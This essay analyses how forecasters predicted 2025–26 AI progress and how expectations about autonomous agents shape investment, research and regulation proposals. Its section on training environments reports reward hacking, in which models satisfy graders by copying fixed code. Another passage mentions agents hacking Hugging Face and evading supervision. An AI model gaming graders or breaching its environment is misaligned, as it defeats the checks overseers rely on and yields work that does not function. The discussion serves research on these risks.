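Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is the best detailed scoring of forecasts so far. Epoch wrote it with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, and AI Digest ran the survey. The 421 forecasters weren't typical. Most of those with any AI experience had five years or less, and half of all forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

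| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
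| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These enthusiasts forecast benchmark results well, with one clear underestimate. Their revenue forecasts were much worse, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure and a growth rate at the high end of what people assumed, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

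People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. FRI hopes to use LEAP to test long-range views by seeing whose short-range forecasts come true. But two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because one of them thinks benchmarks have little to do with real work. The accuracy of their benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right about AGI.

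### The panel's record

LEAP's experts have been less accurate on benchmarks, and where results are in, they have always underestimated progress. In the fourth wave, late in 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as experts and superforecasters had done on three older benchmarks. As a reader noted, though, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

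In the first wave, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's October review of AI forecasts.

METR's results have probably overtaken the time-horizon forecast too. On 8 May, three days before the eighth wave closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success for Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the experts' figure for the end of the year. By November the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success. The 80% horizon has ranged from about a quarter of the 50% horizon, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to an eighth or less, for Claude Opus 4.6. Those ratios would put the best models' 80% horizon at roughly three and a half to seven hours, so they have probably passed the experts' year-end figure and may be close to the eight hours the experts expected in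 2030.

Todd found the same pattern more widely. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd also underestimated AI progress, though he was more optimistic about it than most.

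It is less clear that experts are better than superforecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute also scored a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, which covered subjects from AI to nuclear war. In LEAP's eighth wave, the superforecasters' date for eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the experts' and now looks like the better forecast.

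### Two Millennium Prize problems

The panel's most striking miss was on the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. When FRI asked about them in 2025, mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by the end of 2027. The median forecast was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040.

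AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, along with a version that a computer can check. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Independent mathematicians verified the proof's 17 million lines of code with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

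Under the Brier score, a forecast of 10% for something that happens scores 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. Even careful forecasters will sometimes get such a result, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The run of misses in one direction suggests a bias, but the misses aren't independent, because the same few models produced many of the surprises.

FRI's rules make the forecasts a little harder to score. The question resolves as "yes" only after credible reports from the Clay institute that someone has found a solution. Many panellists who gave low probabilities mentioned that the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so their forecasts may reflect that delay rather than doubts about the mathematics.

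Others did, writing that language models match patterns and can't supply the deep new concepts that such problems need, or that only a new architecture could. Those who gave high probabilities mostly expected improved versions of current models to be enough, especially with proof-checking software and human help. Unless OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their architectures more than outsiders know, this group was right about mathematics, which is a success for the scaling hypothesis in its broad 2026 sense.

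### What the errors show about autonomy

Forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities didn't necessarily underestimate its autonomy. For example, FRI's question about the Millennium problems counted AI solving a problem and AI assisting with one as the same event.

The Navier–Stokes proof is stronger evidence that AI can work unaided than the proof of the more famous Riemann hypothesis, because it involved less human direction. OpenAI's staff had the system attempt all six open Millennium Prize problems, and as many as 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided the search himself, from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together.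 MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Even the Navier–Stokes proof may have benefited from work by people outside OpenAI. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see their work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models.

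The time-horizon forecasts test predictions about autonomy more directly, because METR's agents complete those tasks alone. Forecasters underestimated how well AI could work unaided, at least on software. LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath are much weaker evidence of this ability, since they consist of separate problems with definite answers, and an AI could solve them all and still be unable to run a project for a month.

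One panellist in the second wave predicted more or less this combination, with AI becoming superhuman in "formal closed-system domains like math, code" but needing new architectures to reason about the messy world. The record is consistent with that view, since nearly all the capability questions that forecasters got wrong are about mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Those errors are a good reason to revise doubts that AI could do such mathematics, but a much weaker reason to revise doubts that it could run a hospital department.

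Among scored forecasts, those about revenue come closest to measuring how much people allow AI to do without approval. People pay more for AI than forecasters expected, and some of that money goes to agents that don't need approval for each step. But a company can also spend heavily on AI that drafts text for its staff to check, so higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean that AI is acting with less approval. LEAP's forecast that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030 will have the same weakness when FRI scores it, because "assist" covers everything from correcting spelling to completing a project.

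Only one question in Epoch AI's review comes close to addressing whether AI will have goals of its own. AI Digest's forecasters gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for "model autonomy" from low to medium in 2025, and OpenAI did. The rating covers whether a model could do things such as improve itself or avoid being shut down by its operators, not whether it would try to do them unasked. Even a forecaster who got every benchmark, horizon and revenue figure right could be wrong about whether AI will have its own goals.

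## How the disagreement shapes investment and research

Company spending is a rough guide to what people in the industry believe about autonomous AI. It reflects their beliefs to some degree because a company that is wrong can lose hundreds of billions of dollars, while a forecaster loses only some reputation or a small prize. But a company can also have good reasons to spend heavily on a future it thinks unlikely.

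Suppose the directors of a cloud company see a 20% chance that scaling will produce agents that could take over their market. New data centres would cost $100 billion, and not having them if the agents arrived would cost $600 billion. The expected loss from not building is $120 billion, so the directors build, even though they think such agents are unlikely. Anyone who judged their confidence by the data centres alone would badly overestimate it.

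### The bet on scale

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment) in the third quarter of 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that this was 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January plans, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

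In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow that quarter, meaning their capital spending exceeded their operating cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before. While a company that builds out of current profits may just be keeping up with its customers, one that spends more than it takes in is counting on demand to keep growing.

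The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is also growing quickly, though more slowly than in 2023. It has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are hints of a more recent slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

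Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of arithmetic operations its AI chips can perform grew 2.6-fold. An agent's speed also depends on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, so newer chips can help agents more than their gains in arithmetic alone would. The estimate measures what the hardware could do if people used it for agents, and doesn't show that companies have set chips aside for them.

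AI developers are making their own spending commitments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion, though the two figures may cover different things. At the present rate of spending, either sum would last 14 to 20 years. If spending keeps growing fourfold a year, as it has been, the money would last about two to two and a half years. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects growth close to that.

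### Revenue, rivalry and spare hardware

Much of this money goes towards meeting demand from paying customers, and a company with that demand would build data centres even if its managers had no opinion about autonomy. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business grew 48% and that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled.

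Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results. The count for Amazon and Google was zero. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked instead about customers who buy AI and then buy more storage and networking. About a third of Amazon's capital spending that quarter was outside its cloud business.

AI developers use a lot of their computing power to serve customers. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI, while projections put its research and development computing at about $19 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI planned to spend about three-fifths of the money on something other than making better models. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

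The equipment is also useful under more than one theory of how AI will develop. Google told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the quarter went on servers and networking, which have useful lives of about six years. The same chips can train a language model, train LeCun's kind of world model, or choose which advertisements people see. Buying them is a bet that demand for computation will be high for the next six years, which is much safer than a bet that scaled-up language models will become autonomous.

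Rivalry makes it even harder to infer a company's beliefs from its spending. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would take over the work of improving AI, and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. That is clearer evidence of belief than spending, since a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But the claim involves two beliefs, that the loop can close and that somebody else will close it if Anthropic doesn't. The second would justify much of the spending even if the company were quite unsure of the first.

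### Paying for places to practise

Training environments are further evidence of how companies expect autonomy to arrive. These are simulated workplaces where models can practise with reinforcement learning. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at the companies that build, sell and use them. One such environment is a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings and prices. The model gets a task, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates, and clicks and types until it has an answer. A program called a grader then checks whether the answer is right.

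A simple replica of a website costs around $20,000, and a good replica of a complicated product like the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Nobody has published a reliable total for the industry in 2026.

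Mercor's revenue is a better recent figure for the wider market in expert training data. The company, which hires lawyers, doctors, researchers and other specialists to help train and test models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to these specialists. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs training environments.

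Developers' willingness to pay $300,000 for an imitation of Slack suggests that they think pretraining alone won't produce agents that can work unaided, or won't do so soon enough to be worth waiting for. If they expected larger text predictors to become competent agents by themselves, they could wait for the next model. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months its gains came from post-training and reinforcement learning.

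SemiAnalysis also says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from scaling pretraining during the same period. Agentic training itself requires a base model that is good enough to succeed occasionally, because a model learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts and learns nothing from tasks it always fails. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2–3% of the time. At a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts have about a 73% chance of including a success, compared with about 6% at a 0.1% pass rate. A stronger base model can therefore make a useless training environment useful, which gives a company that believes in agentic training a reason to scale pretraining as well.

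A billion dollars is small beside what the same companies spend on computing, equal to about 5% of OpenAI's projected research computing for 2026. But that comparison understates how much they are investing in practice, because practice also uses computing power. Mechanize, a company in the business, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task. If tasks cost $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million of them, and the computing needed to practice on them would cost another $2.4 billion.

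The money buys the ability to work unaided. Somebody else chooses the objective of every task, so the environments give a model no practice in choosing its own, though they can still teach it to pursue the wrong one. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task, for example by finding the repaired code in a later version of the project and copying it. They said that models had improved in this respect over the previous year, but that graders still needed many rounds of correction. A company that buys many badly graded tasks could be paying to train the behaviour that believers in instrumental convergence worry about.

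### The companies betting on other routes

Several well-known researchers have raised money to pursue the view that scaling is not enough. LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, as Dina describes. AMI had $1.03 billion by June 2026, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) calls it one of the best-funded contrarian bets in AI. The same article reports that research in late May by people close to LeCun supported some of the theory behind his JEPA design but found that current models are still brittle.

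David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to do without human data, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, a European record for a first funding round, according to 中财网's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026). Kahn (2026) says in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence plans to build a safe superintelligence without selling lesser products first. Sutskever said in his November 2025 interview with Patel that the company had raised $3 billion. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations.

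The last column of the table shows how long Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together took to spend the same amount on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

| Organisation | What it thinks is missing | Money raised | The four companies spend this in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | A model of how the world responds to actions | $1.03 billion (June 2026) | 11 hours |
| Safe Superintelligence | Learning that generalises as well as a person's | $3 billion (November 2025) | 32 hours |
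| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience instead of human data | $1.1 billion (April 2026) | 12 hours |
| LawZero | Prediction without goals or actions | About $30 million (June 2025) | 19 minutes |

The four smaller organisations have raised $5.2 billion in total, equal to a little over two days of the large companies' spending. That comparison is not very fair, since most of the large companies' spending has nothing to do with testing research ideas. The gap is much smaller when the $5.2 billion is compared with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing, although the smaller organisations have to make their money last for years.

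Sutskever gave Patel a similar argument. He said large developers spend much of their computing power on customers and divide the rest among many projects, so their advantage on any one idea is smaller than their totals suggest. He also pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, was trained on two graphics chips, and the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, on no more than 64. He accepted that building the very best system takes far more computing power. A small company may be able to find a missing idea but then need a large company's money to show that it works.

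The relative amounts invested in scaling and in its alternatives don't measure the market's odds on scaling, because investors can back an alternative without thinking it is likely to work. Someone who buys shares at a $5 billion valuation, and thinks success would make the company worth $500 billion, breaks even on average at a 1% chance of success, ignoring later share issues and the years of waiting. The same investor could reasonably also own shares in Google.

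LawZero's small budget is even weaker evidence of whether its approach would work. If a Scientist AI prevented other companies' agents from causing harm, most of the benefit would go to people who never paid for it. Gwern's economic argument also applies, because customers usually want the task done for them. A system designed not to act has to rely on donors, and its funding would probably be small even if every researcher thought the design was sound.

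The line between scale and the alternatives is also blurry. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls Silver's company, Ineffable, an "anti-LLM" developer while reporting its deal to use Nvidia's newest chips. Ineffable rejects pretraining on human text but is scaling reinforcement learning, which makes it one of the purest bets on scale in the broad 2026 sense of the word. World Labs (2026), which builds AI for three-dimensional spaces, agreed in September to join the chipmaker AMD, partly to get "closer to the hardware".

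Richard Sutton left the AI company Keen in July to start a lab that aims at AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). That is roughly the power a human brain uses, and far less than a single leading AI chip uses. The goal can still fit with his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which was about methods that can make use of more computation, because a method that learns well on 20 watts might learn even better with far more power.

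### Narrower research

Investment in scaling also changes what other researchers work on. In the AAAI panel's survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. The panel's 2025 report has chapters on the diversity of research approaches and the role of academia. The panel was concerned that the success of large neural networks would crowd out other methods, including the symbolic ones that many of its members think necessary. Universities can't afford to train models at the companies' scale, so the panel wanted them to concentrate on work that companies have less reason to do, such as independent evaluation and long-term research without an obvious product.

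Two-thirds of the survey's respondents worked mainly in academia, so they had an interest in concluding that academic work needs support. But the concern is reasonable. A doctoral student who spends four years on an unfashionable method may find that reviewers want a comparison with the largest commercial models and employers want experience training them. Sutskever, who isn't an academic, told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left the field with more companies than ideas. He thought companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, since buying more chips reliably improved the results, while research might produce nothing.

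Whether scale leads to autonomy is harder to answer because outside researchers can run clean experiments on model size only with fairly small open models. A university with enough computing power to train one family of large models, with and without agentic training, could learn more about the effect of scale than it would from another dozen surveys.

Sara Hooker, who used to run the research lab of the AI company Cohere, has made the most developed case against relying on scale. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Researchers had worked out the main method for training neural networks decades before the networks became useful. They became useful partly because graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, turned out to be very good at the arithmetic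 involved. If the chips had suited some other kind of program, researchers might have seen another kind of AI as the natural path.

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker argued that extra training compute has become an unreliable way to improve models. Small recent models often beat much larger ones from a year or two before. Hooker attributes this to better data, better post-training and more computation when models answer, and thinks an industry focused on size will miss these sources of progress. Hooker has since co-founded Adaption Labs, a company working on AI that keeps adapting as people use it.

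Comparing small new models with large old ones shows that methods have improved a lot, but not that a large model trained with the new methods would be no better than a small one. When researchers hold the method fixed, larger models usually still do better. AgentFounder's largest model beat a far bigger rival, which supports Hooker, but it also easily beat its own smaller versions. Developers also scale the computation models use when answering. Hooker's case is strong against making models larger and changing nothing else, but few developers in 2026 plan to do that.

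The hardware argument has held up better. Companies will own hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips with five or six years of life left, so they will prefer ideas that use those chips. That could make it hard to sell them Sutton's 20-watt learner, even if it is a better idea.

### What safety researchers choose to study

Expectations about autonomy also shape safety research. Someone who expects agents to work alone for weeks within a year or two needs to know how long agents can already work alone, whether they would evade supervision, and how fast they are taking over AI research. This expectation motivates METR's time-horizon measurements and its study of progress inside Anthropic, as well as LawZero's planned guardrail for other developers' agents.

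People who doubt that autonomy is near have more use for research on how today's systems fail. Examples include the work on agent reliability by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, and research on the misinformation and privacy problems that many AAAI members named. If agents will need supervision for decades, whether a hospital's software answers the same question consistently matters more than whether it could copy itself to another computer.

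The two groups can propose different research in response to the same event. If LeCun is right that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face because of a badly designed test environment, engineers should build better-sealed environments and write clearer instructions. Better sealing would be a sensible precaution on either view, but even if it worked, a researcher who believes in instrumental convergence would still want to know whether the agents would do something similar in other settings and whether more training makes that more likely.

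Some research is useful whichever forecast turns out to be right. Reward hacking is a commercial nuisance today, because an agent that fakes its test results produces code that doesn't work, and it would be far more serious in an agent that nobody was checking. An agent that can tell when it is likely to fail would be useful both to a hospital in 2026 and to an AI company that has automated its research. With limited money, these seem like the best problems to fund first. It is harder to decide what to spend on research that would be useful in only one future, such as preparing for AI that improves itself with no people involved.

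### Proposals to pace AI development

Some people in the industry want governments to act on the forecast that AI research will be automated. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

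In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and 70% of the AI researchers in AAAI's survey also rejected the idea of halting research on AGI until people know how to control it fully.

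The waiting period makes most sense if AI is about to take over AI research. If a developer produces a much stronger model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen that cycle by at most a third to a half, and probably by much less, because staff could keep working with the older model in the meantime. If AI had shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait could make it three or four times as long. The rule therefore suits an uncertain forecast, because it slows development a lot if the forecast is right but relatively little if it is wrong.

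The rest of the plan requires companies to pay for risk assessments and outside testers whether or not their models are improving themselves, and the power to block training could do real damage if officials used it badly. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that organisations will take decades to hand over control would probably prefer rules about where people may use AI, enforced by the regulators who already oversee hospitals and power grids.

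David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that established companies want rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. The charge has some merit, since Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and could easily pay for evaluators that a new developer might struggle to afford. However, a law limited to the leading developers would spare most small companies, and the waiting period would be hardest on whichever company had the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic. Sacks's objection is a reason to write the rules carefully, but Amodei could have a commercial motive and still be right about automated research.

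According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that, despite its warnings, it will accept embedded evaluators but won't pace development on its own, because the other measures have to apply across the industry. This is consistent with the view that a rival would take its place if it slowed down. Anthropic is therefore asking for a law to slow the automation of AI research while telling shareholders that its business depends on achieving that automation. These positions are compatible, but they make the company's spending a poor guide to what its leaders want to happen.

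### Whether the investment makes the forecast come true

If enough people believe that scaling will work, they will fund more of it, and the results may then seem to prove them right. Something similar happened with Moore's law, the 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to use it as a timetable, each investing in time for the next doubling because it expected the others to do the same. AI developers, chipmakers and electricity companies now coordinate in much the same way around expected demand for computing.

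Believing in an AI method isn't enough to make it work, though. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build powerful computers for reasoning with logic. Its engineers built the machines, but the intelligent systems people had hoped for didn't follow. The scaling forecast depends partly on the claim that errors fall as computing power grows. Money can buy the computing power, but it can't make that claim about learning true, and investors could have lost their money testing it.

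The timing of recent progress also counts against the simplest version of the argument, that spending on hardware drives progress directly. Growth in new computing capacity has slowed since 2023, while METR's time horizons have grown faster. The leading developers did increase their own spending faster than the world total, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and new chips take time to install. But that spending growth is still far below what Whitfill's power law would require, so agentic training and AI's own help with research probably account for much of the difference. Both also depend on investment, but more on what the money bought than on the amount.

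AI companies' own use of agents may create a stronger feedback loop than data centers do. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would mean a 4,000-fold increase. But if agents make researchers faster, a company that believed in agents early would have better ones sooner, and its forecast would have helped bring about that result.

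Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing probably won't be the immediate obstacle to scaling, even though the largest developers are planning projects that cost far more than their profits. Physical supply may be a firmer limit. Developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If the leading developers use a quarter of all AI computing power, and their use grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it in a little over three years. After that, their use could grow only as fast as the total. Making the total grow faster would be difficult because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

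Investment may have more effect on whether agents are allowed to act without approval. A company that has bought $100 billion of chips needs revenue from them, and an agent that waits for a person to approve each step does less paid work per hour than one that doesn't. The company's salespeople will want customers to turn on automatic approval. Hospitals and banks can refuse, and their regulators can require them to, but software companies have fewer reasons to refuse. So a belief that agents will soon work unsupervised could make unsupervised agents more common in programming without making them more reliable.

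Amodei's proposals exist because people believe that AI is about to automate AI research. If governments adopt them, that automation may arrive later than expected. If 2027 passes without the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project expects, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or government action delayed the automation.

The scaling forecast could look more accurate than it is, most plausibly because investment in scaling crowds out other methods. If nearly all the money goes to one method, that method will produce nearly all the successes, and nobody will know what the others could have done. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have now raised about a billion dollars each to test other methods. If they spend it well and still fall far behind, lack of money will be a less convincing explanation than it was in 2024. If one of them builds an agent that learns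 a new job in a week, the large companies will probably have enough chips to copy it.
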